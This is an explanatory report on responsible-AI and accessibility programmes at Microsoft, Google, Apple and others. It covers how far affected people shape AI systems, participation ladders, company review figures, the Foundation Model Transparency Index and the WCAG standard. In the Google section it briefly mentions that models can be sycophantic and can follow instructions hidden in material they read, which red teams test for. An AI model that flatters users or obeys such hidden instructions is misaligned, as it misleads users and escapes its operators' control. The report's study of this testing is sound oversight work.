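# Responsible-AI and accessibility programmes at large technology firms: what they do and how far affected people shape them

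## What the programmes are and what counts as involvement

A responsible-AI programme at a large technology firm is the staff, rules, reviews and tests the company uses to try to find and reduce harm from its AI systems. An accessibility programme is the staff, standards, features and support it uses to make its products usable by disabled people. Both depend on hearing from people outside the company. The programmes' existence is easy to establish, but it is much harder to tell whether what those people say ever changes an AI model.

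Accessibility work grew out of the disability rights movement, laws and technical standards, while responsible AI began with principles that companies wrote for themselves from about 2018. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* currently lists six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The difference in origins matters to anyone who wants to check the work. A tester can check whether a button has a label that a screen reader (software that turns on-screen content into speech or braille) can read. Testing whether a system treats "all people fairly" first requires someone to decide which people to compare, which errors to count and how large a gap to tolerate. When the principle is a company's own, the company usually makes those decisions.

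The two programmes overlap, since Microsoft's inclusiveness principle covers "people of all abilities". Responsible AI also has some outside guidance. The best-known American example is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is under way.

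### Whose involvement

"We worked with users" can refer to several groups with little in common. For software that scores recorded job interviews, the customer is the employer who buys it, and the end user is the recruiter who reads the scores. A domain expert might be an occupational psychologist who tells the developer what good teamwork sounds like in an answer. A data annotator is paid to rate old recordings so that the model has examples to learn from. The applicant belongs to the affected community, the people who bear the system's effects. According to NIST's *Appendix A*, which defines the roles around an AI system, affected people "do not necessarily interact" with it.

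In real products, some of these categories overlap. Hirevue's *The science behind AI scored* explains that the company, which sells interview assessments, trained its models on ratings of tens of thousands of answers supplied by job candidates. Hirevue's own psychologists rated the answers, first separately and then by consensus, so the experts were also the annotators. In the modular version described in Hirevue's *AI Short Form Explainability Statement* (2026), customers work with the psychologists to decide which competencies a role requires.

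Job applicants screened by Workday's personnel software are neither its customers nor its end users, and those who object may have to go to court. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He alleged that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WFTV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). The software allegedly blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

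Annotators are the group most easily overlooked. The NIST appendix has no entry for them, while *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats data workers as a separate group and calls their labour "often invisible". According to *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022), more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries checked the roughly 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a dataset behind much of modern image recognition. These workers took part in building the dataset, in a sense, but the research team set their tasks.

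Domain experts are more closely involved in decisions. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team building a chatbot with specialists in teaching. The specialists wrote model conversations and helped set the evaluation criteria. They also reported fatigue from repetitive tasks, struggled to design criteria because they knew little about AI, and worried about putting their expertise into training data.

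### How much power

The usual way of grading involvement goes back to American urban renewal. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, one of which she had advised. She arranged what she saw as a ladder of eight rungs:

- Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, are not participation at all. Officials use the meetings to "educate" or "cure" the residents.
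- Informing, consultation and placation are tokenism. Residents hear and are heard, or even sit on a board, and officials keep the right to decide.
- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control give residents real power, from a right to negotiate up to a majority of the seats or full management.

Two of her cases sit on the consultation rung but ended differently. In New Haven, officials called a large meeting about a grant proposal that residents had not helped to write. They asked for a show of hands on each component, such as a health clinic, and told the audience that this was participation in planning. In Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. Residents answered that the same shopkeepers gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which few others nearby would do. The planners dropped the education programme and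 agreed to create credit institutions instead. Participation on a low rung can therefore have a large effect, but nothing guarantees that it will.

Arnstein knew the ladder was crude. She wrote that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group.

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, adapted this tradition to AI and reduced it to four levels. At the lowest level, consulting, people state preferences, for instance by ranking options that somebody else drew up. At the second, including, they deliberate about such options. At the third, collaborating, they help create the candidate designs. At the highest, owning, which includes Arnstein's citizen control, they shape the procedure as well as the result. The framework grades a project separately on why it seeks participation, what is open to discussion,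 who takes part and in what form, so a project can score high on one of these and low on another.

The boundaries between these levels are open to interpretation. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) used the same four levels to sort 59 works. It classed deliberation about predefined policy options as consulting, whereas Delgado and colleagues had given it as their example of including. A level on its own is therefore weak evidence of how people were involved, and it helps to know what the participants did.

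Delgado and colleagues also applied their scheme to 80 research papers whose authors reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface. Eight let them influence the model itself, such as its features, objective or decision threshold. None let them conclude that AI was the wrong solution. Project leaders picked most of the participants in 74 projects, and only three projects kept community members involved throughout. Most of these teams had set out to do participation well and were willing to publish the details, so ordinary product teams probably don't do much better.

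### The case for participation and the warning against it

The practical argument for involving affected people is that they know things designers do not. Denver is a clear example. Birhane and colleagues argue that projects without such knowledge rely only on technocratic or elite perspectives, and fail as a result. They add that participation can make decisions more accountable and leave communities with skills and networks that outlast the project. The moral argument is that people should have a say in what governs their lives, even if their involvement does not improve the product.

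A company can appear to involve people without doing so in any substantial way, which Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) called "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguished participation as work (labelling images, or solving the puzzles that prove a visitor is human), participation as consultation (a workshop or two) and participation as justice (a long partnership with mutual benefit). AI depends heavily on the first kind, which is often unpaid and done without consent. They doubted that companies could manage the third, because a product makes money by spreading to new settings at little extra cost, and partnerships do not spread that way. The incentive is real, but they supported this argument with examples rather than data, and it may be too strong.

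Birhane and colleagues share much of the worry, even though six of the seven worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind. In one of their cases, a volunteer network of over 400 people built translation benchmarks for African languages. Companies could profit from the results while the speakers gain little. Māori speakers in New Zealand faced the same danger. In 2018 they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then refused to give corporations the data and required that anything built on it benefit Māori first. Of the cases here, this is the closest to ownership, and it depended on the speakers being able to refuse corporations access.

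One of the 12 practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, and argued that this was better than nothing. If the alternative is no contact at all, a short consultation can only add information. But if the company then cites the session as a reason not to give participants a say in any decision, they may end up worse off than if they had not taken part. Arnstein made the same complaint about consultation, which gave officials proof that they had gone through the motions. *The urban right to AI* (2026) repeats the concern for city governments, warning that organisations can pick the input they like while keeping control of the agenda.

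### Where input can land

People's influence also depends on when a company involves them. By the time it shows them a finished product, it has settled most of the questions they might have wanted to raise. Most involvement happens at one of six stages.

| Point | What someone decides there | Example from a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Whether to build the system, and for what purpose | Should software score interviews at all? |
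| Training data | Which examples the model learns from, and who labels them | Whose past interviews, and whose ratings? |
| Post-training | How the model behaves after its first large-scale training | Does it learn to disregard a stammer? |
| Evaluation | What to measure, and what result is good enough | How often does it misjudge disabled applicants? |
| Interface | What people see and can do | Can an applicant ask for a human interviewer? |
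| Release decision | Whether to launch, delay or withdraw | Does the tool go on sale if it misses its target? |

Input on the interface can help people a great deal without changing the model. A model change, in the strict sense, is a change in training data, training, written behaviour rules or release. Evaluation is an in-between case, because a bad result changes the model only if someone with authority acts on it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to ensure that bad results are acted on, using a hiring filter as an example. Those affected would agree on measures of bias and binding thresholds before development starts, and the developer could not deploy a system that missed those thresholds in evaluation.

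In actual projects, people take part less often in building the model than in earlier or later stages. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and counted every stage at which people took part. They took part in problem formulation in 85 projects and evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and model development in 9. The figure for problem formulation is far more favourable than anything in Delgado and colleagues' 80 papers, probably because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions. The catalogue is also incomplete and leans towards public and civic projects. Still, in both collections, which were assembled under different rules, people outside the development team rarely help build the model.

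General-purpose models make this harder. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, graded the main ways AI developers involve people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training, paid raters compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. This rates as "consulting" on every criterion, since the developer has already decided what the ratings are for. Public exercises to write rules for a model, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system fail or cause harm, rate as "including" at best. Suresh and colleagues attribute this "participatory ceiling" to companies having little incentive to share control, and to developers of models meant for everyone having no particular community to answer to.

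They propose moving participation to narrower settings, such as a shared medical speech model that patient groups help to build and audit, or one hospital's decision whether to use it. Even researchers sympathetic to participation find it hard to scale. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), communities helped to define what a good picture of their own culture looks like, but the paper concedes that the method is not feasible across the thousands of communities a large provider serves. The drawback of narrower participation is that it can leave the company's base model unchanged.

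### Four questions for any claim of involvement

A claim that people shaped an AI system can be broken into four questions: who was asked, at what stage, what power they had, and what would have been different without them.

Mushkani proposes a similar minimum record of the stage, the participants, the decisions they influenced and the mechanism that turned input into a decision. Answering the fourth question takes more than this record, because a company can document a mechanism that never altered anything. Existing rules also do least to answer this question. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) observes that governance frameworks call for documentation and impact assessments but rarely tie community input to a change in the system.

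Bachmann and colleagues define the comparison formally. Let f be an AI system, X an input such as a job application, and P₁ to Pₙ the stated preferences of n affected people or groups. The system's output is f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ), and f(X) is its output when it ignores those preferences. If the two are always the same, the participants had no effect, however many there were and even though the system treated them equally. If the two differ, the next question is whether the participants prefer the result, since input can also make things worse for those who gave it. The comparison needs many trials because most AI systems give varying answers to the same input, so a single changed answer could be chance.

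Answering the fourth question outside the laboratory requires a record of what would have happened without people's input. Denver had one because the planners had already settled on consumer education when the residents objected. A company can create one by keeping the pre-consultation version or by training a second model without the input.

Different parts of the test need different kinds of evidence. Company reports show what a firm says it did, often through activity measures, which count work such as reviews held or staff trained. Interviews with staff can reveal who had the power to stop a product, and reorganisations show whether they kept it when priorities changed. Case studies follow input through a project, usually as told by the people who ran it. Experiments come closest to answering the fourth question, but often use models that were never released. Feedback data show who gives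 feedback and who is missing. Product tests show whether a product works for disabled people, but rarely why.

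## Responsible-AI programmes in company reports, and how outsiders score them

Microsoft and Google each regularly publish reports on their responsible-AI work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) runs to more than 60 pages and follows several products through testing and review. It explains well what the work involves, but it is much weaker evidence of what the work changes, because Microsoft chose the examples and published few results.

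### From principles to release at Microsoft

Microsoft turns its six principles into requirements through an internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which dates from 2019. The company has just rewritten the standard, which now separates systems that Microsoft develops from other firms' applications that it only deploys. For systems Microsoft develops, the standard sets different requirements for models, platforms on which customers build, and finished applications. Core requirements apply to everything in a category, while scenario requirements apply to particular risks, such as those of AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

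One scenario covers chatbots that remember their users and hold open-ended conversations. Teams that build these chatbots must keep them from behaving like people and help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled, with stronger safeguards for young users. This part of the rewrite comes closest to a model change because it sets rules for how a system behaves.

A product team then works through steps that follow the NIST framework. In the mapping step, it records what the system is for and which risks apply, using a central catalogue of several dozen risks. In the measurement step, the team runs its own tests, and Microsoft's central red team tries to break the most novel and high-impact systems. Over the past year, the company also worked with ten outside firms on general red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in dangers such as biological and cyber weapons.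 To manage the risks, a team might filter what users ask and what the system answers, require a person to approve certain actions, or document the system's limits more clearly.

Before release, generative AI products go through a review. Employees answer a few factual questions about the product, and an automated process matches the answers to a set of requirements. Microsoft counted nearly 2,500 such reviews between July 2025 and June 2026. A second review, called Sensitive Uses, applies if a system could do any of the following:

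- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, for example by deciding who gets healthcare first;
- cause serious physical or psychological injury;
- restrict human rights, as cameras with computer vision might restrict the right to assemble.

The Sensitive Uses team handled more than 450 cases in the same 12 months, almost a quarter of the just over 1,900 it has handled since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar automation, and nearly 30% involved custom systems for particular customers. A product can go through both reviews, so adding the two totals could count some products twice. After release, Microsoft monitors its products and uses what it learns from incidents to adjust its policies and safeguards.

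Microsoft reports more than 450 reviews in a year but not how many led to a change, a delay or a refusal, so reviewers could be blocking a great deal or approving nearly everything. The company does have rules that can stop a system. It bans some uses altogether, and the team behind one customer-service agent halts deployment if automated tests fall short of its quality bar. But Microsoft doesn't say how many times such rules have stopped anything.

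### Copilot Health

The most detailed example involving outside people is Copilot Health, a section of Microsoft's chatbot where users can combine health questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices. It went through a Sensitive Uses review because health information is sensitive. The product team and Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI identified two main risks: the chatbot might rely on poor sources, or it might answer without asking for important facts. Microsoft's example of the second risk is a user who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot.

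Clinical and safety experts helped to design large-scale automated tests. More than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries, along with members of the public, then judged the chatbot's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety. The team also involved Microsoft's disability and accessibility staff early in development. To improve the chatbot's sources, the team used a credibility framework from the US National Academy of Medicine and added answer cards by Harvard Health for more than 500 common conditions and treatments. It designed the chatbot to ask follow-up questions, with the user's consent, to fill gaps in what users say. Before launch, the team did user research with people from different socio-economic backgrounds. It released the chatbot to selected adults in the United States in May 2026.

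The testing is substantial and the remedies match the risks, but it is harder to tell what the participants contributed. Microsoft publishes no scores from the clinicians, before or after any fix, and names no change that they caused. Its own staff identified the two risks it describes during the mapping step, so the clinicians may have changed the product's direction or only confirmed that it was ready.

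The same problem applies to accessibility. Asking specialists early is good practice, but these were Microsoft employees, and the company does not say what they asked for or mention disabled patients among the testers.

The only visible effect of user research was on the release. Microsoft limited the first launch to US adults because that matched the people it had studied, so the makeup of the study group helped determine who got the product, regardless of what participants said about it.

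The case study of Microsoft's image generator MAI-Image-1 links a finding to a change more clearly. Testers noticed that the system might draw children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety system more sensitive and accepted that it would now block some harmless pictures. The case study records the finding, the response and the trade-off, which is more than most of the others do. However, the team changed the safeguards around the model, and Microsoft's own testers prompted the change.

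### Google's shorter account

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, covers similar topics in 16 pages. A launch review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, and separate reviews cover the applications that Google builds on them. Reviewers ask whether a product's safeguards are adequate for its risks.

If a model's output violates Google's content policies, the company can put filters around the model or change the model itself. It changes the model through two forms of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Google's responsible-AI process can therefore lead to changes in the model itself, but it is unclear who can initiate them.

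Most of the people mentioned in Google's report are specialists. Its Content Adversarial Red Team completed over 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images and video. Google let the UK AI Security Institute try Gemini 3, the main model in the report, before its release, and had outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, assess it. Google says Gemini 3 became less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and better at resisting instructions hidden in material it reads, but does not give the size of either gain.

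After launch, Google combines automated monitoring with human review. It asks for user feedback, studies usage logs and watches social media for complaints, so users can be heard, at least in aggregate. Google's 16-page summary describes no consultation with a named affected group about how a system should work or whether to release it. The communities it mentions are mostly beneficiaries, such as Aboriginal communities in rural Australia who receive AI-supported eye screening. A summary of this length leaves a lot out, so Google may consult more than it describes, although the summary does cover flood forecasting and fusion research.

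### Whom Microsoft asked, and about what

Microsoft names many more groups. Its own staff had the largest part in rewriting the Standard, with more than 80 employees contributing from over 30 teams in research, engineering, policy, security and product development. Outside experts contributed through workshops and roundtables, including one with the consultancy Ethical Resolve that was meant to inform the new Standard. These people understand AI governance, but probably only some of them belong to the groups that AI systems harm.

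Another workshop, with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil-liberties group, covered chatbots that remember their users. Microsoft writes that it used findings from a workshop of this kind to refine its policies on memory. This is one of the few places where the company connects outside advice to a rule that product teams must follow. Microsoft does not say which part of the policy changed, so outsiders cannot check how much the experts influenced it.

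Young people had a more active role. Microsoft and Cyberlite, an online-safety education organisation, worked with 131 students aged 12 to 18 in India and Singapore on a guide to AI companions, the chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Forty per cent of the students feared that dependence on AI would make them "stop thinking for themselves". On the four levels of participation, this looks like collaborating, because the students helped to create the guide. But the guide advises other teenagers on using companion chatbots and does not change the chatbots themselves, so teenagers are left to adapt if a chatbot encourages dependence.

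Microsoft has also set up a youth council of 13- to 17-year-olds from the United States and Europe. One member, a 17-year-old from California, wanted AI to help students brainstorm and understand a subject but leave the critical thinking to them. A developer could act on this by, for instance, having a study assistant ask for the student's own attempt first, then testing whether students did more of the reasoning. Microsoft quotes the remark but does not report whether anyone acted on it.

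Workers are an especially clear example of an affected community, since their employer usually chooses the software. In January 2026 Microsoft Australia signed an agreement with the Australian Council of Trade Unions that covers AI training for union leaders, cooperation on skills policy, and ways for workers' experiences to inform how systems are built. The two held a workers' summit in Sydney in April. In the United States, Microsoft has asked workers and labour leaders for feedback through a partnership with the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation.

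A standing agreement is more useful than a single workshop because workers can raise the same complaint again if nothing happens. But Microsoft does not say that the unions can block a system or are entitled to a reply, and it does not name a product that has changed because of them.

Ordinary users and developers gave input on narrower questions. Microsoft took part in a forum run by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, where people from the United States and India discussed how open AI agents should be about their actions and how much human oversight they need. It also supported researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who surveyed AI builders, end users and policymakers about transparency documents and tested a draft handbook with study groups. Microsoft states that it used the Berkeley findings in its own transparency practices. That is a definite use of outside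 input, but it affected the documents about a model rather than the model itself.

In these examples, outsiders without technical or professional expertise mostly influenced guides and documents, or took part in discussions with no reported result. Employees, clinicians and security testers worked most closely with the systems. The main exceptions are Microsoft's language projects, such as Project Gecko and Samiksha, in which communities in Africa and South Asia help to design or evaluate the technology.

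### Counting work and measuring results

Most of the numbers in the two company reports measure activity rather than what the work achieved, though for most of them it is easy to think of an outcome measure.

| Reported figure | Company | Outcome measure that would complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 450 Sensitive Uses reviews in 12 months | Microsoft | Systems changed, delayed or refused |
| Nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews in 12 months | Microsoft | Serious problems that surfaced later in approved products |
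| More than 100 red-team operations in 2025 | Microsoft | How often the same attacks worked before and after fixes |
| Over 350 content red-team exercises in 2025 | Google | How often the same prompts produced harmful content before and after fixes |
| Over 250 clinicians in the Copilot Health tests | Microsoft | Share of unsafe answers before and after the tests |
| 99% of employees trained in business conduct, including responsible AI | Microsoft | Problems that staff caught because of the training |
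| 131 students in workshops on AI companions | Microsoft | Changes in how a companion chatbot treats teenagers |

Activity figures have some value, because a review can only stop something if it takes place. A company that reported ten reviews for 2,500 products would deserve suspicion. But the figures can rise simply because a company launches more products, which probably explains part of the increase at Microsoft.

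Microsoft's data on reported problems come closer to measuring outcomes. Its security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In the company's breakdown of cases, 28% were "not a vulnerability" and 13% involved harm derived from AI. Microsoft says it used lessons from the cases to adjust its safeguards. These figures count problems that somebody found, but they do not show how many people suffered harm, how quickly Microsoft fixed the problems, or whether the problems became rarer.

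Both companies publish outcome measures for the benefits of AI. Microsoft reports that developers finished certain coding tasks 55% faster with its GitHub Copilot assistant, and that its human-resources teams handled 20% more cases with AI support. Google describes a project in Nigeria in which its flood forecasts triggered cash payments to more than 3,250 households before the water arrived, and reports a 90% drop in food insecurity. The cash itself presumably accounts for much of that drop. Neither report has a comparable figure showing a fall in harm to a particular group.

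Harm is harder to measure than speed because it can be rare or delayed, and the person affected may never contact the company. But that cannot explain every gap. Microsoft staff examined more than 2,000 pictures from MAI-Image-2, the successor to the image generator above, and found that "a very small number" were potentially harmful. They must have had the exact number, and publishing it would have provided a baseline for judging the next version.

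### Scoring what companies disclose

Outsiders cannot attend launch reviews, so the best-known scorecard rates companies on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many products are built. A company earned a point for each of 100 indicators on which it disclosed enough about its flagship model. The indicators cover how the company built and released the model, what the model can do, and what happens when people use it. For example, one point depends on disclosing the instructions given to workers who produce training data.

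Seven companies submitted their own transparency reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers collected the information themselves, with some help from AI agents whose findings they checked by hand. They also discussed the disclosures with the companies.

The average score was just under 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The five largest or best-known developers fell in between. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual AI survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, breaks the scores down by topic. The last column below gives the share of points each company earned for disclosing its model's impact after release.

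| Company and model | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Points earned on impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | −5 | 29% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | −6 | 29% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | −2 | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | −14 | 14% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | −29 | 14% |

By this measure, Meta published the least of the five, and Amazon earned no points for disclosing impact. The scores of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are mainly AI developers, do not set them apart as a group from the broader technology firms. All five did much better on disclosing their rules for users. The average developer earned 69% of the points for its acceptable-use policy, compared with 29% for impact.

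Apple and Microsoft are not among the 13 companies, so there is no current score to compare with Microsoft's long account of itself. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) records that Microsoft submitted a report for the previous edition. The index also assesses only one flagship model per company, so a low score does not show that a firm publishes little about accessibility or its other products.

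The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the drop exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. According to Stanford CRFM's summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the 2025 edition updated the indicators, made several stricter and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. Some of the decline is real, however. Wan and colleagues point out that AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but no longer does.

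Even a perfect transparency score would not show that a company's programme works. Companies earn points for publishing information, so a company gains more points by disclosing a terrible result on a bias test than by halving its error rate without reporting it. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions of the index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. These rankings do not show whether their models became more or less harmful over those two years.

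Disclosure is still useful, because outsiders cannot check a claim without it. The index also seems to have changed what companies disclose. When companies were first asked to submit reports for it, in 2024, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each. That figure is an outcome measure by the standard applied to the company reports above, but it measures the effect of the index.

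### Published tests of harm

Test results are closer to what affected people need to know. Stanford HAI looked at seven leading models from around the end of 2025 and recorded which benchmarks (standard tests) their developers reported. Nearly all the developers gave results on shared tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding. Most entries were blank for nine tests of safety and responsible AI, including a social bias test called BBQ. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two of the nine.

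The companies run internal evaluations, so the blanks do not prove that nobody tested. Fairness is also hard to capture in a single test, because a good measure for hiring software may be useless in a hospital. However, if a company uses only private tests, outsiders cannot tell whether its models are improving.

A Slovenian benchmark in the same chapter tests models on the same kind of common-sense questions in standard Slovenian and in the dialect of Cerkno, a small town. GPT-5 scored 99.8% in the standard language and 88.6% in the dialect, and Mistral Medium 3.1 fell from 90.0% to 53.2%. These public results show dialect speakers how much worse a model serves them, which a count of reviews or workshops would not. If a developer consulted these speakers and then repeated the test on its next model, the change in scores would be a usable outcome measure.

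Improving an AI system on one measure can make it worse on others. Stanford HAI describes an experiment by Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), who trained image classifiers with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise so that nobody can pick out individuals in the training data. Privacy improved on all four datasets, but fairness got worse and accuracy fell by up to 33 percentage points in some set-ups. A company that reported only the privacy result would mislead its readers, even though what it reported was true.

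The chapter's broader statistics are harder to interpret. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, added 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. AI use also grew, and the database leans towards English-language news, so the increase does not show that responsible-AI programmes are failing. A survey of businesses in many industries found that the share with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. Over the same period, the share that rated their own response to AI incidents excellent fell from 28% to 18%. Having a policy evidently did not make companies more confident in handling incidents, although some may have become more honest in rating themselves.

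### Who reports on social harms

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, made the most thorough comparison of what developers and outsiders report. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They checked each for coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They also interviewed developers.

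The developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. Part of the difference in rigour may come from the study's method. Reuel and colleagues accepted blog posts and press releases from developers, but kept only peer-reviewed papers from their main search for third-party studies. They also looked only at general-purpose models, so a company's fairness test of a finished hiring tool would not count. Neither choice explains the decline in developers' reporting on bias.

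Outsiders can test a released model for stereotypes, but only the developer can say authoritatively where the training data came from or how it treated the people who labelled the data. The main source of information about data workers' treatment is therefore the company that hired them or hired their contractor.

Companies could also share what they know in research papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted generative AI papers on high-risk areas of use after release and found 67 from corporate AI groups (4% of their papers) and 217 from academic groups (6%). Only six of the corporate papers dealt with behavioural topics, and neither group had any on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Companies may study these subjects privately. The count predates Microsoft's 2026 work with teenagers on AI companions, so the subject may now be getting more attention.

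In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that the gaps arose because reporting on social impact had low priority unless it helped people to adopt the product or the company needed it to comply with a rule. Microsoft's recent publications fit that explanation. The company published summaries of its training data before a California law on the subject took effect, and released a data summary and a model card for MAI-Image-1 under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

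## Accessibility programmes in company accounts

In accounts of their accessibility programmes, the large firms announce many new features for disabled people, and a growing share of these use AI. The firms say much less about disabled people changing the underlying general-purpose models.

### Offices, support desks and staff groups

Neil Barnett became Microsoft's chief accessibility officer in 2026, a post within the company's legal and public-affairs organisation, GeekWire reported. He had spent the previous decade building Microsoft's neurodiversity programme and its Disability Answer Desk, a support service that has helped more than two million customers. His predecessor, Jenny Lay-Flurrie, who is deaf, had led the company's accessibility work since 2016. Her work also led to Microsoft's employee group for disabled staff, according to *Jenny Lay-Flurrie*, a profile by Disability:IN,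 a business network for disability inclusion.

Microsoft also has accessibility staff in its product groups. Covington (2025), a product manager for accessibility in one of those groups, described changes to the Microsoft 365 apps in *Accessibility, a year in review*. A central office in a legal department can set rules and deal with regulators, but the product groups fix the software.

The Answer Desk covers Microsoft 365, Windows, Xbox and Surface computers. Microsoft also offers an AI tool, Ask Microsoft Accessibility, that answers questions about the accessibility features in its products, such as how to turn on captions. A person at the desk can also take unexpected complaints, for instance that a screen reader reads a chatbot's answers in the wrong order. The figure of two million counts the customers helped, not the faults that Microsoft fixed because they called.

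Chris Sano, the accessibility architect for Microsoft's meeting software, Teams, presented in American Sign Language at the company's 2026 Ability Summit, an accessibility conference. Someone in that job presumably has a regular say in how Teams works, unlike the summit's audience.

Sarah Herrlinger is Apple's senior director of Global Accessibility Policy and Initiatives. Apple, Google and Amazon run support services for disabled customers, and Google also invites disabled people to sign up for user studies. A user study normally counts as consulting, one of the four levels of participation, because the company decides what to test.

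### A standard that outsiders can check

All the large firms draw on the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) from the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body. Version 2.2 dates from October 2023. The guidelines have four principles, which are that people must be able to perceive the content, operate the controls and understand both, and that the page must be robust enough to work with tools such as screen readers. The specific criteria under these principles have three levels, A, AA and AAA. Most laws and company policies set AA as the target.

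Many of the criteria are precise. For contrast, a tester measures the relative luminance of the text and its background on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and calculates

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

where L₁ is the lighter colour and L₂ the darker. Black on white gives 21, and ordinary text needs at least 4.5 to pass at level AA. Anyone with the page open can repeat the calculation.

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) also apply to a chatbot's website. A person who cannot use a mouse must be able to reach the send button from the keyboard, and a screen reader must be able to announce status messages, such as a notice that an answer is ready. But a chatbot could pass every WCAG test and still fail to understand a user whose speech is slurred by Parkinson's disease, or send a wheelchair user to a station without a lift. WCAG has no criterion for either failure, so a company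 can truthfully report that an AI product meets the guidelines even when the model works badly for disabled people.

### What the programmes produce

Accessibility programmes can change three things about AI, and companies have recent examples of each.

| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Features for disabled people that use AI | Apple's image descriptions for blind users; Google's captions that convey sounds as well as words |
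| How people use a general AI product | Meta's setting for fuller descriptions on its smart glasses; typing to Apple's voice assistant, Siri |
| The general model | The Speech Accessibility Project, which collects recordings from people with speech disabilities to improve speech recognition; videos from Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, that Microsoft can use in training |

Companies mostly describe features in their accounts of accessibility programmes, and they save many of the announcements for Global Accessibility Awareness Day, the third Thursday in May. Apple (2026) announced more than a dozen updates that week and scheduled most of them for later in the year. It described all of them as features, settings, developer tools or accessories, and none as a change to the general models behind Apple Intelligence, its brand name for AI functions.

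Apple's update gives VoiceOver, its screen reader, more detailed descriptions of photographs, scanned bills and personal records. Blind users can also press a button on an iPhone, ask what the camera is pointing at and then ask follow-up questions. People who operate a phone by speech because of a physical disability previously had to give Voice Control a control's exact label or number, but can now say "tap the purple folder". Another feature generates subtitles on the device for videos that have none, such as a clip from a relative. Older tools include Personal Voice, introduced in 2023, which lets people who may lose their speech make a synthetic copy of their voice.

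In the announcement's footnotes, Apple warns people not to rely on VoiceOver or Magnifier, its app for people with low vision, for navigation, medical diagnosis or anything else where a mistake could hurt them. Those are some of the situations in which a blind person might most want a description. The warning is sensible, but Apple published no error rates with it, and a blind person often can't check the total that the phone reads out from an energy bill, as a sighted person could by glancing at it. According to the footnotes, the new Voice Control also works only in English in four countries, and the subtitles only in English in the United States and Canada.

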